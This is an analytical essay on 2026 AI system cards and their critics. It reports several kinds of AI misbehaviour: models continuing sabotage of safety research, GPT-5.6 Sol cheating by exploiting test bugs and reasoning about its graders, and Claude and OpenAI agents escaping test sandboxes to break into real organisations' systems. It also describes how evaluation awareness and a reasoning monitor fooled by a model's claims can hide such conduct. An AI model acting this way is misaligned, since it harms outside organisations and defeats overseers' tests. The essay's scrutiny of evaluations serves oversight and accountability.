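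Simula's most serious charge is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Simula mentions three declines, and the charge fits some better than others.

In tests by AISI, Mythos 5 compromised research on AI safety about seven times as often as Mythos Preview. The card gives the rates as 14% for Mythos 5, 2% for Mythos Preview, and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

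AISI's test was narrower than Simula's summary suggests. AISI gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already started sabotaging a safety experiment, then checked whether it would continue. When given ordinary research work without such a record, Mythos 5 never compromised the research. Simula's summary omits this and describes the behaviour as the model working against attempts to evaluate it, so someone who read only the summary would think that Mythos 5 sabotages research of its own accord.

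AISI called the increase "noteworthy" because a model that has started behaving badly might continue to do so, but AISI was unsure what the result implied for real use. It gave percentages without the number of trials, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

Simula is right about the headline in this case. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and doesn't mention the sabotage result. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Both statements refer to a broad set of tests and may well be accurate. But on this test Mythos 5 was 14 times as likely as Opus 4.8 to continue the sabotage, and one sentence in the summary would have been enough to report that.

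The second decline concerns conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic does mention it in the executive summary. The card gives the share of long conversations in which each model responded appropriately:

| Model | Through the API | In Anthropic's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not offered |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
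| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | not offered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

If the margins are 95% intervals, the margin on the 16-point drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is about 19 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The 20-point gap with Sonnet 4.6 is probably too large to be chance. Anthropic's own experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than its predecessors.

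Anthropic says in the summary that updates to its app's standing instructions "largely dealt with" these issues. The last column supports this claim for people who use the app. The updates don't help a firm that builds a counselling service through the API, because the firm's users don't get the instructions. Further into the card, Anthropic advises such firms to add their own safeguards, and says that the instructions worked less well on one of the problems, a tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping. So Anthropic disclosed the decline prominently, but the readers most affected would find the reassurance misleading.

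On the third decline, Simula says that Mythos 5 is less effective at blocking prompt injection (attacks by hidden instructions). The results were more mixed. Anthropic reports the best score yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, but scores between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic can call these middle scores "broadly comparable", and a critic can call them a regression, depending on which earlier model they compare against. A developer that releases a model every few weeks will often have an earlier model that makes the comparison favorable.

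The executive summary of the same card does include one of its most worrying results. Anthropic says there that its judgement on CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, is "much less clear" than for previous models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The evidence included a crop-disease exercise like the later one for Mythos 5.1, but in this one two of the three generalist teams did better than all three teams with specialists. The summary is no more reassuring than the body on this result, so Anthropic did not consistently present results more favourably in the summary.

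Simula adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable regressions, and argues that the pattern extends across the industry.

### A safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic published the card on 9 June 2026, it included a paragraph about people using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. For such requests, Anthropic had added safeguards that "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

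Simula criticises Anthropic for reducing the model's performance without explicitly telling users. Anthropic had told the public, but only in a document of more than 300 pages. If Fable 5 failed at designing a training system, a user could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had reduced its performance. Outside testers would have had the same difficulty. This also made the limitations stated in the card harder to use.

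The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card at length, wrote about the same paragraph and explained why Anthropic might have chosen secrecy. If users can see when a request is passed to a weaker model, those who want to evade the safeguard learn exactly which requests trigger it. Anthropic would then have to block a much wider range of requests than it would with a hidden safeguard, which would inconvenience many more innocent users.

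He still thought it was a serious mistake. Once people know that a model may secretly do worse, anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage, so distrust spreads far beyond the 0.03% of traffic affected. He also criticised Anthropic for burying the disclosure in the card and for presenting the measure purely as a matter of safety. There is some support for the second criticism in the card, where Anthropic first justifies the safeguards by the danger of speeding up AI development elsewhere, but calls them "competitive use safeguards" in a later heading.

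Anthropic reversed the decision within two days, after what Mowshowitz describes as a huge negative reaction. The safeguard now sends such requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. Simula's summary doesn't mention the change.

Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog, writing that it had "updated the behavior of these safeguards" and that they now trigger a fallback to an Opus model. It didn't mention that the first version was hidden, so someone reading the current card would have trouble working out what the complaint was about.

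### Mowshowitz's section-by-section reviews

Mowshowitz goes through a card in order, noting what has changed since the previous one and giving his opinion. He has no fixed criteria, but he remembers many earlier cards, which makes him good at noticing when a number has changed or a claim has softened. In June he pointed out that the alignment risk from Mythos 5 was still officially "very low". The executive summary calls the risk "low", while the body calls it "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Someone who had read only the June summary would have seen no change when Anthropic formally raised the rating to "low" in August.

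In his review of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, he praises the card's candour but flatly refuses to believe one of its conclusions.

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing weaknesses in its automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores the results. Anthropic listed seven things the audit doesn't cover well, including very long tasks, situations with several AI agents, behaviour that varies by language, and impossible tasks. He thought two of the gaps looked easy to fix, since Anthropic could translate the scenarios and add some impossible tasks.

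He also thought the list left out the audit's biggest weakness, that it is automated. Claude models both question and score the model they are examining, so they may share its blind spots. Anthropic had acknowledged part of this problem in June, when it warned that scores Opus 4.7 had awarded on a different test "may inherit that model's biases."

Mowshowitz did not believe Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was getting close to its Tier 2 threshold for cyber abilities but had not reached it. A Tier 2 model can carry out cyber operations entirely on its own, develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a system. He thought the model had probably reached this level. Anthropic was already applying safeguards suitable for a Tier 2 model, and Mowshowitz sees a habit among the leading companies of playing down risks in words while taking sensible precautions in practice.

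The test results don't settle the disagreement. Mythos 5.1 succeeded at least partly in 98.4% of attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and got full marks on another cyber test. On a harder set of 869 tasks, some of them impossible, it solved 264, compared with 247 for its predecessor. These scores are impressive for exploiting flaws, but they are little evidence of whether the model can invent new kinds of attack, which Tier 2 also requires. Anthropic said that it had not yet seen the model do this, and the value of that statement depends on how hard Anthropic looked. Mowshowitz offers no example of a new method either. His judgment is reasonable but uncertain, and another experienced reader could disagree.

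Mowshowitz is more persuasive when he puts the card's own numbers together. In a test of prompt injection through a web browser, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 21 of them against older models that the safeguards had passed the request to. A measure against misuse was therefore exposing ordinary users to models that attackers could fool more easily. Mowshowitz suggested that customers should be able to turn this fallback off and let the request fail, or send it to a more robust model such as Opus 5. A checklist would not have produced this suggestion, because Anthropic had reported all the numbers properly.

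### How much depends on the reader

The three readings agree that the weakest part of a card is usually the step from the results to the conclusion or summary. None accuses a developer of inventing results. But all three are based on published documents, so they can't show whether a developer left out something worse.

Stein-Perlman's main criticism, that OpenAI didn't explain why o3's scores were compatible with its conclusion, depends least on judgement because anyone can check it against the report. His argument about elicitation requires more trust because he chose the examples and had to guess at the cause.

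Simula compares the card with others, which gives it a standard that a reader of one document lacks, and the figure of seven times is correct. Words like "quietly" and "reassuring" are judgements, and they fit the sabotage result better than the self-harm result. Simula also commits the fault it finds in Anthropic, because its summary gives a striking figure without the condition that changes its meaning.

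Mowshowitz relies on judgement the most and is open about it. He observes that Anthropic's decisions on some thresholds now rest largely on impressions, because the models have outgrown the formal tests. He accepts this from Anthropic and OpenAI because he thinks they have mostly acted responsibly so far, but he wouldn't accept it from most of their competitors or as a basis for regulation. A reader who trusts the two companies less could agree with him on every fact and still find the cards inadequate. He also works fast and sometimes drops a qualification. For example, he presents the crop-disease exercise as cutting 72.5 working days to 16 hours. The work did take 16 hours, but the 72.5 days is an average of expert graders' guesses at how long it would have taken without AI.

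### Why the fullest cards attract the most criticism

Cards that disclose more give critics more to criticise. Simula could report the sabotage result because Anthropic had invited AISI to test the model and published AISI's findings. Stein-Perlman could question the RE-Bench scores because Anthropic had published them, along with a note that they weren't comparable to METR's. For Google DeepMind's biology tests, he could say little more than that the company had shared results on six multiple-choice tests and hadn't compared them with human scores. That criticism is serious but takes only two or three sentences, while a 300-page card can supply dozens of smaller ones.

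Readers can also compare long cards from the same developer. A company will face questions if a figure it published later gets worse or disappears, as happened with Anthropic's warning about LAB-Bench and its details on contamination. It would avoid those questions by never publishing the figure. Some of the criticism of Anthropic would probably come whatever the length of its cards, because its models are among the most capable and so get more attention than most.

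The number of complaints about a card is therefore a poor guide to its quality, and ranking developers by complaints would reward those that publish least. The response to the hidden safeguard shows how complaints can discourage disclosure. Users were furious when Anthropic disclosed it, and the company withdrew the safeguard two days later. The disclosure left users better off, but an executive at a rival company might conclude that Anthropic should have left it out of the card.

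## What evaluators could not test, and what came out later

Outside testers use the model themselves and may receive internal evidence, so they can sometimes see what critics of the published documents can't. Some testers also publish reports, and readers can compare the limits stated there with the developer's account of the same work. Incidents that emerge after a release provide another check on what the developer knew when it wrote the card.

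### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here is the time a skilled person would need. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours is

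p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested using the same basic agent software. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that a task ruled out, for instance to uncover hidden information about the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

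| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success removes many of the failures that would pull the curve down, so the estimate of h is far beyond the range the tasks can measure. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, so the curve could cross one half almost anywhere. The interval for the resulting estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

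METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

METR still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than a measurement because the scores came from the developer and a long-term trend can't show whether a particular model is an exception.

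### What OpenAI repeated and what it left out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises METR's work and links to the full report. It repeats the main limitation: the result depended on how cheating was treated, the rate of cheating was unusually high, and METR did not consider the measurement robust.

It leaves out all three figures. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and from that spread a reader could see how little METR could measure, which isn't clear from "not robust" alone. Still, there is a reason to omit the figures, since a reader who saw 11.3 hours would probably remember the number and forget that METR had disowned it.

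OpenAI also suggests that the behaviour may reflect "improved instruction following" and training meant to make the model more persistent. Persistence is plausible, and OpenAI saw similar behaviour in its own tests. But better instruction following is an odd description of a model that uses methods the task forbids. METR gave a more neutral explanation, that the prompts and the wording of the tasks could affect the rate of cheating, in addition to the model's own tendencies.

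The card's summary softens METR's report most by omitting two of its warnings. METR began by noting that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

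The other warning is about future models. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since a company that catches this would probably catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR said that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish a model that misbehaves less from one that hides it better, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

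METR's conclusion is also weaker than the rating it appears to support. METR said the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI made the stronger claim that the model falls below High, which is a lower threshold. OpenAI doesn't attribute that claim to METR, but a hurried reader who finds METR's judgement in the same chapter could easily assume that METR had endorsed it.

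### Time, access and the right to redact

METR lists what OpenAI gave it: the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. But neither METR's report nor OpenAI's summary states how long METR had to use them, and the same list could describe three days of access or three months. The Audit Cards survey found that reports seldom covered testers' access and resources well, and METR's report is better than most on access.

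Testers may also lack full access to the models they use for comparison. The UK's AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the older models in its comparisons. OpenAI repeats this limit in the card and advises caution about the comparisons.

METR's recent work on Anthropic shows how much conclusions can depend on access. METR's statement in the September card for Mythos 5.1 was preliminary and did not cover Anthropic's thresholds, though Anthropic called it "consistent with" its own assessment. METR later examined one of those thresholds with much more evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

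METR was answering different questions in September and November, and perhaps considering different models, so the two statements don't contradict each other. Still, the phrase "consistent with" in the September statement partly reflected how little METR had set out to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as that review and drew on the same access. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and used staff interviews, informal polls and internal data. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

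A much smaller review had appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version of that report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. All three work with METR, so the same organisation has now published reviews on quite different terms:

| Review | What METR had | The developer's rights | What METR reports about their use |
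|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers from OpenAI | Review and approval | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | No redactions, mostly minor changes of wording |
| Speed of AI research, November | Extensive non-public data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

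The review with the deepest access is also the hardest for outsiders to check. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that the undisclosed evidence exists but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

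Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would help others go faster too, and so increase the danger METR was assessing. The argument has some force, but withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, as McCandlish acknowledged when he called it commercially sensitive.

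### Written tests and the missing laboratory trial

OpenAI ran four written tests of practical biology on the GPT-5.6 family and compared the best score on each with the performance of experts:

| Test | Best GPT-5.6 score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.5% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 43.5% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, counting refusals as correct | 84.1% | 80% |
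| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.0% | 36.4% |

OpenAI has improved on its 2025 report on o3 by printing the threshold for every test and using the harder version of the virology test that SecureBio recommends. It also warns that the last two tests may have become too easy, because GPT-5.6 scored lower on them than GPT-5.5.

That explanation is convincing for a score of 84% but less so for one of 48%, because a ceiling that low would have to come from flawed questions or marking. OpenAI also suggested chance, which fits better. With 156 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points either way if the questions are independent. It is probably wider here, because the questions come in groups of three from the same protocol.

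OpenAI concludes that it should treat all three models in the family as High for biology as a precaution, and adds that "wet-lab uplift studies may ultimately change this conclusion." These studies measure whether people do better at real laboratory work with a model's help, which no written test can show.

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet on laboratory tasks that together represented the main steps of producing a virus. About 5% of those with a model completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

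The result is only partly reassuring about those models. Four or five people succeeded in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The group with a model also did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Cards therefore report rising scores on written tests, while the best evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory concerns models from a year earlier. The delay is partly unavoidable, because a trial of this size takes months to run and analyse, and large developers now release models every few weeks. A company would have to hold back a model to include its own trial in the card.

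A developer can still tell readers how old the evidence is. OpenAI's explanation of its biology rating mentions "previous wet-lab uplift studies" without naming the models that the participants used. Naming those models would help a biosecurity official judge whether the studies are relevant to the model on sale.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use, because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Testers usually look for this awareness in the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks like a test.

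AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would continue sabotage that had already begun. The model actively continued it in about 1% of cases and showed awareness of being evaluated in 9%. OpenAI repeats AISI's warning to interpret the results cautiously because of this awareness and the limited range of scenarios.

How much caution is appropriate depends on awareness that the model doesn't express. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves at a rate q when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share a of cases, the tester sees a rate of

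r = (1 − a) × q, so q = r / (1 − a).

With r at 1% and a at 9%, q is 1.1%, so the correction makes little difference. But if the model suspected a test in 90% of cases and mentioned it in only 9%, q would be 10%. The published figure for awareness is a minimum because testers can't see suspicions that the model doesn't mention.

Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, found that in 16% of samples GPT-5.6 Sol voiced suspicions that it was being tested, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating the caveat that the model may be less aware of tests or may only show its awareness less, rather than presenting the drop as progress. But its account of Apollo's work is a summary, so readers can't tell from it whether Apollo had other reservations.

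OpenAI's summary of METR's report doesn't mention that METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave this as one reason to fear that future models could learn to evade monitoring.

The card has a separate section on what OpenAI calls metagaming, when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI found more of this in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, especially on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI says readers can treat affected tests much like tests whose questions the model saw in training. Good behaviour on those tests may therefore not reflect how the model behaves elsewhere.

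OpenAI partly addresses this problem by having the new model write the final reply in real past conversations, then checking those replies for bad behaviour. In this setting, the model almost never voices suspicion that it is being tested. For coding work, OpenAI also has to simulate the computer system. When it asked a model to pick the real record from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time. A perfect simulation would give 50%, so this one is fairly convincing.

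But replaying past work covers only situations that users or staff have already created, so it is likely to miss rare ones in which a model does something new. Both OpenAI and Anthropic encountered such situations within weeks.

### The break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how Claude models broke into three organisations' systems. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. But the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

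Anthropic had published several cards by the time it disclosed the first three:

| Model | Break-in | Card | Did the break-in come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | February 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | April 2026 | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 9 June 2026 | Probably |
| Internal research model | April 2026 or later | Not released | – |

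The Mythos 5 break-ins probably happened before the model's release. Anthropic says they happened in tests that it regularly runs before a release, but it doesn't give the date.

The cards had described milder versions of the behaviour. Anthropic points out that it had reported Claude Mythos Preview taking reckless steps to find login details, and Claude Fable 5 talking itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. A careful reader could have learned that Claude models sometimes pursue a task too hard and find excuses for doing so, but would have had no reason to expect that a model had attacked a real company. Anthropic accepts that the incidents were more severe than anything in its cards, and that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this serious.

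Anthropic could have discovered the three incidents earlier with fairly little effort. The records were available, and once it searched them for signs of internet access, it found all three within a day. It also says that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But it had no particular reason to look, because it believed the tests were sealed off. The two victims it was able to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic began the search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident of its own.

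The volume of testing explains why nobody came across the incidents by chance. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. On the scale Anthropic used in its September card, this behaviour would count as "rare", which is accurate but omits that three organisations had suffered a break-in.

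The timing of the Claude Opus 5 card is more awkward, because it is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the three incidents. Anthropic had begun its search and stopped all its cyber tests the day before. The card gave a "very low" risk rating, which Anthropic later raised because of the incidents. The staff who finished the card may well not have known about the search. Anthropic also had a good reason not to disclose the incidents at once, since it first had to contact the victims, which it did on 27 July. The dates are consistent with an ordinary lag inside a large company, and outsiders can't tell from them who knew what.

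Anthropic later had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. It was reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

By September, after re-running the models from various points in the transcripts, Anthropic had changed its mind on both points. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. In these re-runs, the newest model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

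Anthropic also built a test that recreates the situation. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the June card, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model. This may have been a fair summary of the tests Anthropic had at the time, none of which combined an unsolvable task with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

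The investigation also affects how much weight to give a card's statement that monitoring found no instances of a behaviour. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claims that nothing was real. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch such behaviour.

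A later discovery like this proves that an unknown existed when the developer wrote the card, but not that the developer concealed it. To show concealment, an outsider would need evidence of what specific people knew and when. If nothing is discovered later, that doesn't show the card was right either, since perhaps nobody has looked. Anthropic went on to search about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. A developer that never searched would have nothing to disclose and might appear safer.

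When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, nobody had yet found the January incident, in which an early version of the model broke into outside systems during testing, so neither METR nor Anthropic could take it into account. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That statement about public use was still true, and METR (2026) said in its announcement of the review that it had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's report.

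### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed an incident just over a week before Anthropic disclosed its own. Several OpenAI models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. The current version of the GPT-5.6 card is dated 9 July, so OpenAI could not have known about the attack when it issued that version.

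OpenAI did know that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended, sometimes by getting around security restrictions, and said so in the card. It also reported that the model, when given an impossible task in one of AISI's cyber tests, had run code on an outside service and set off a security alert. METR had described the model breaking into the workings of METR's tests to learn about the answers. In August, after investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored.

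These warnings were more specific than the ones in Anthropic's cards, and OpenAI published them before the attack. OpenAI also reassured readers that "absolute rates remain low". That is useful to an individual user, since most people will never see the behaviour. But for a company that runs huge numbers of tests, the expected number of incidents is the rate multiplied by the number of runs, so a serious case that occurs once in 20,000 runs will eventually happen. If a card gave both the rate and the number of runs, readers could calculate this themselves.

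OpenAI also stated in the card that, in its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller related model could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Whether the July attack counts against this depends on which models took part and how well defended Hugging Face was. OpenAI was reporting the results of particular tests and did not claim that they showed a limit on what its models could do to a real company.

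### Proposals for deeper access

Frontier AI Auditing, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would let outside auditors examine training processes, computing budgets and records of decisions, and interview staff, as well as test the model. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

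Several of the proposal's authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would probably gain business from such a system. The proposal therefore deserves careful scrutiny, though the incidents of 2026 give it some independent support. Anthropic found the transcripts containing the fourth break-in while assembling material for METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation led it to look again before METR had reported anything.

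The terms of METR's investigation of the break-ins are close to those Brundage and colleagues describe. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR. The November report on the speed of research was separate work.

More access won't help with a danger that nobody thinks to test for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. An auditor with every transcript in July would still have had to ask whether the tests were cut off from the internet. Outsiders with different experience are somewhat more likely to ask such a question, particularly if they choose what to examine. This is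 why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only confirming results that the company has selected.

To get around the problem of redaction, they also suggest that the auditor publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. For METR's November assessment, this would keep the details of Anthropic's research from its competitors while letting someone other than METR and Anthropic's staff check whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

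## Late, short and missing cards, and what the law requires

Outsiders can compare a card with other evidence only after the developer publishes the card. Several times in 2025, a developer released a model and published its card weeks later or not at all. Critics could accuse these companies only of breaking promises, because no American law set a deadline for safety documentation until January 2026.

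### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. Critics said this violated commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google never mentioned safety in its announcement.

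Google published a card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. According to Fortune, it was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version was fully available.

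This defence does not count a preview as a release. Google seems to have applied the same rule earlier to Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a web page that lists the company's cards, has none for that model and notes that it was "an experimental model only". But people could already use the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a preview that gives dangerous help is as harmful as a finished product that does. A preview may change before the final version, which is a reason to wait, but Google could revise the card as the model changed, and it did so on 9 May.

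In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". In the opening paragraph of the May version, Google replaced this promise with a sentence about updating model cards from time to time. The longer report appeared in late June, according to Fortune (2025), and by then Google had published the results on chemical and biological risk that Reed and colleagues scored. Google therefore published at least some of what it had promised, but someone who read only the May card wouldn't have known to expect it.

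In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that the UK's AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. The reply addressed whether the models had been tested, but the lawmakers were complaining about how long the public had waited for the results.

OpenAI didn't plan a card for GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model "is not a frontier model". OpenAI had also said that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI had stronger models for other work, but the company alone decided what counted as a frontier model. A month after the launch, it published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a web page.

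xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a short card on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised the company for releasing the model without documentation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not published the results. Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card only three months earlier. Still, anyone could check their complaint, and it was correct.

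### Two claims about missing cards in 2026

In *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom write that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with "any kind of extensive model card documentation". This is probably fair if "extensive" means comparable to what OpenAI or Anthropic publishes, because the earlier Grok cards were only a few pages long. But they also cite Grok 4.6 as an example of models that had "only recently started publishing any information at all", which is wrong, since xAI had published a card for Grok 4 a year earlier and one for Grok 4.1 in November 2025.

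The other claim, that there was "no gemini 3.5 model card", conflicts with Google DeepMind's list, which includes a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash last updated on 19 May 2026. The researcher Andy Jones made the claim about two months later, in a July 2026 exchange with the researcher David Rein about cards of 319, 77 and 26 pages. Jones may have meant Gemini 3.5 Pro, which has no card on the list, but Google shelved that model.

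The same list would mislead anyone using it to measure delays. It gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests a three-month delay, although the first card appeared after three weeks. Readers need the date of the first version to tell whether a card was late, but developers often replace the old file with the new one.

### What a page count can show

The longest card in the exchange between Rein and Jones has about 12 times as many pages as the shortest. A longer card has room for more tests, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of a very short one. Google could not have properly described its methods for several biology tests in six pages that also covered everything else about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

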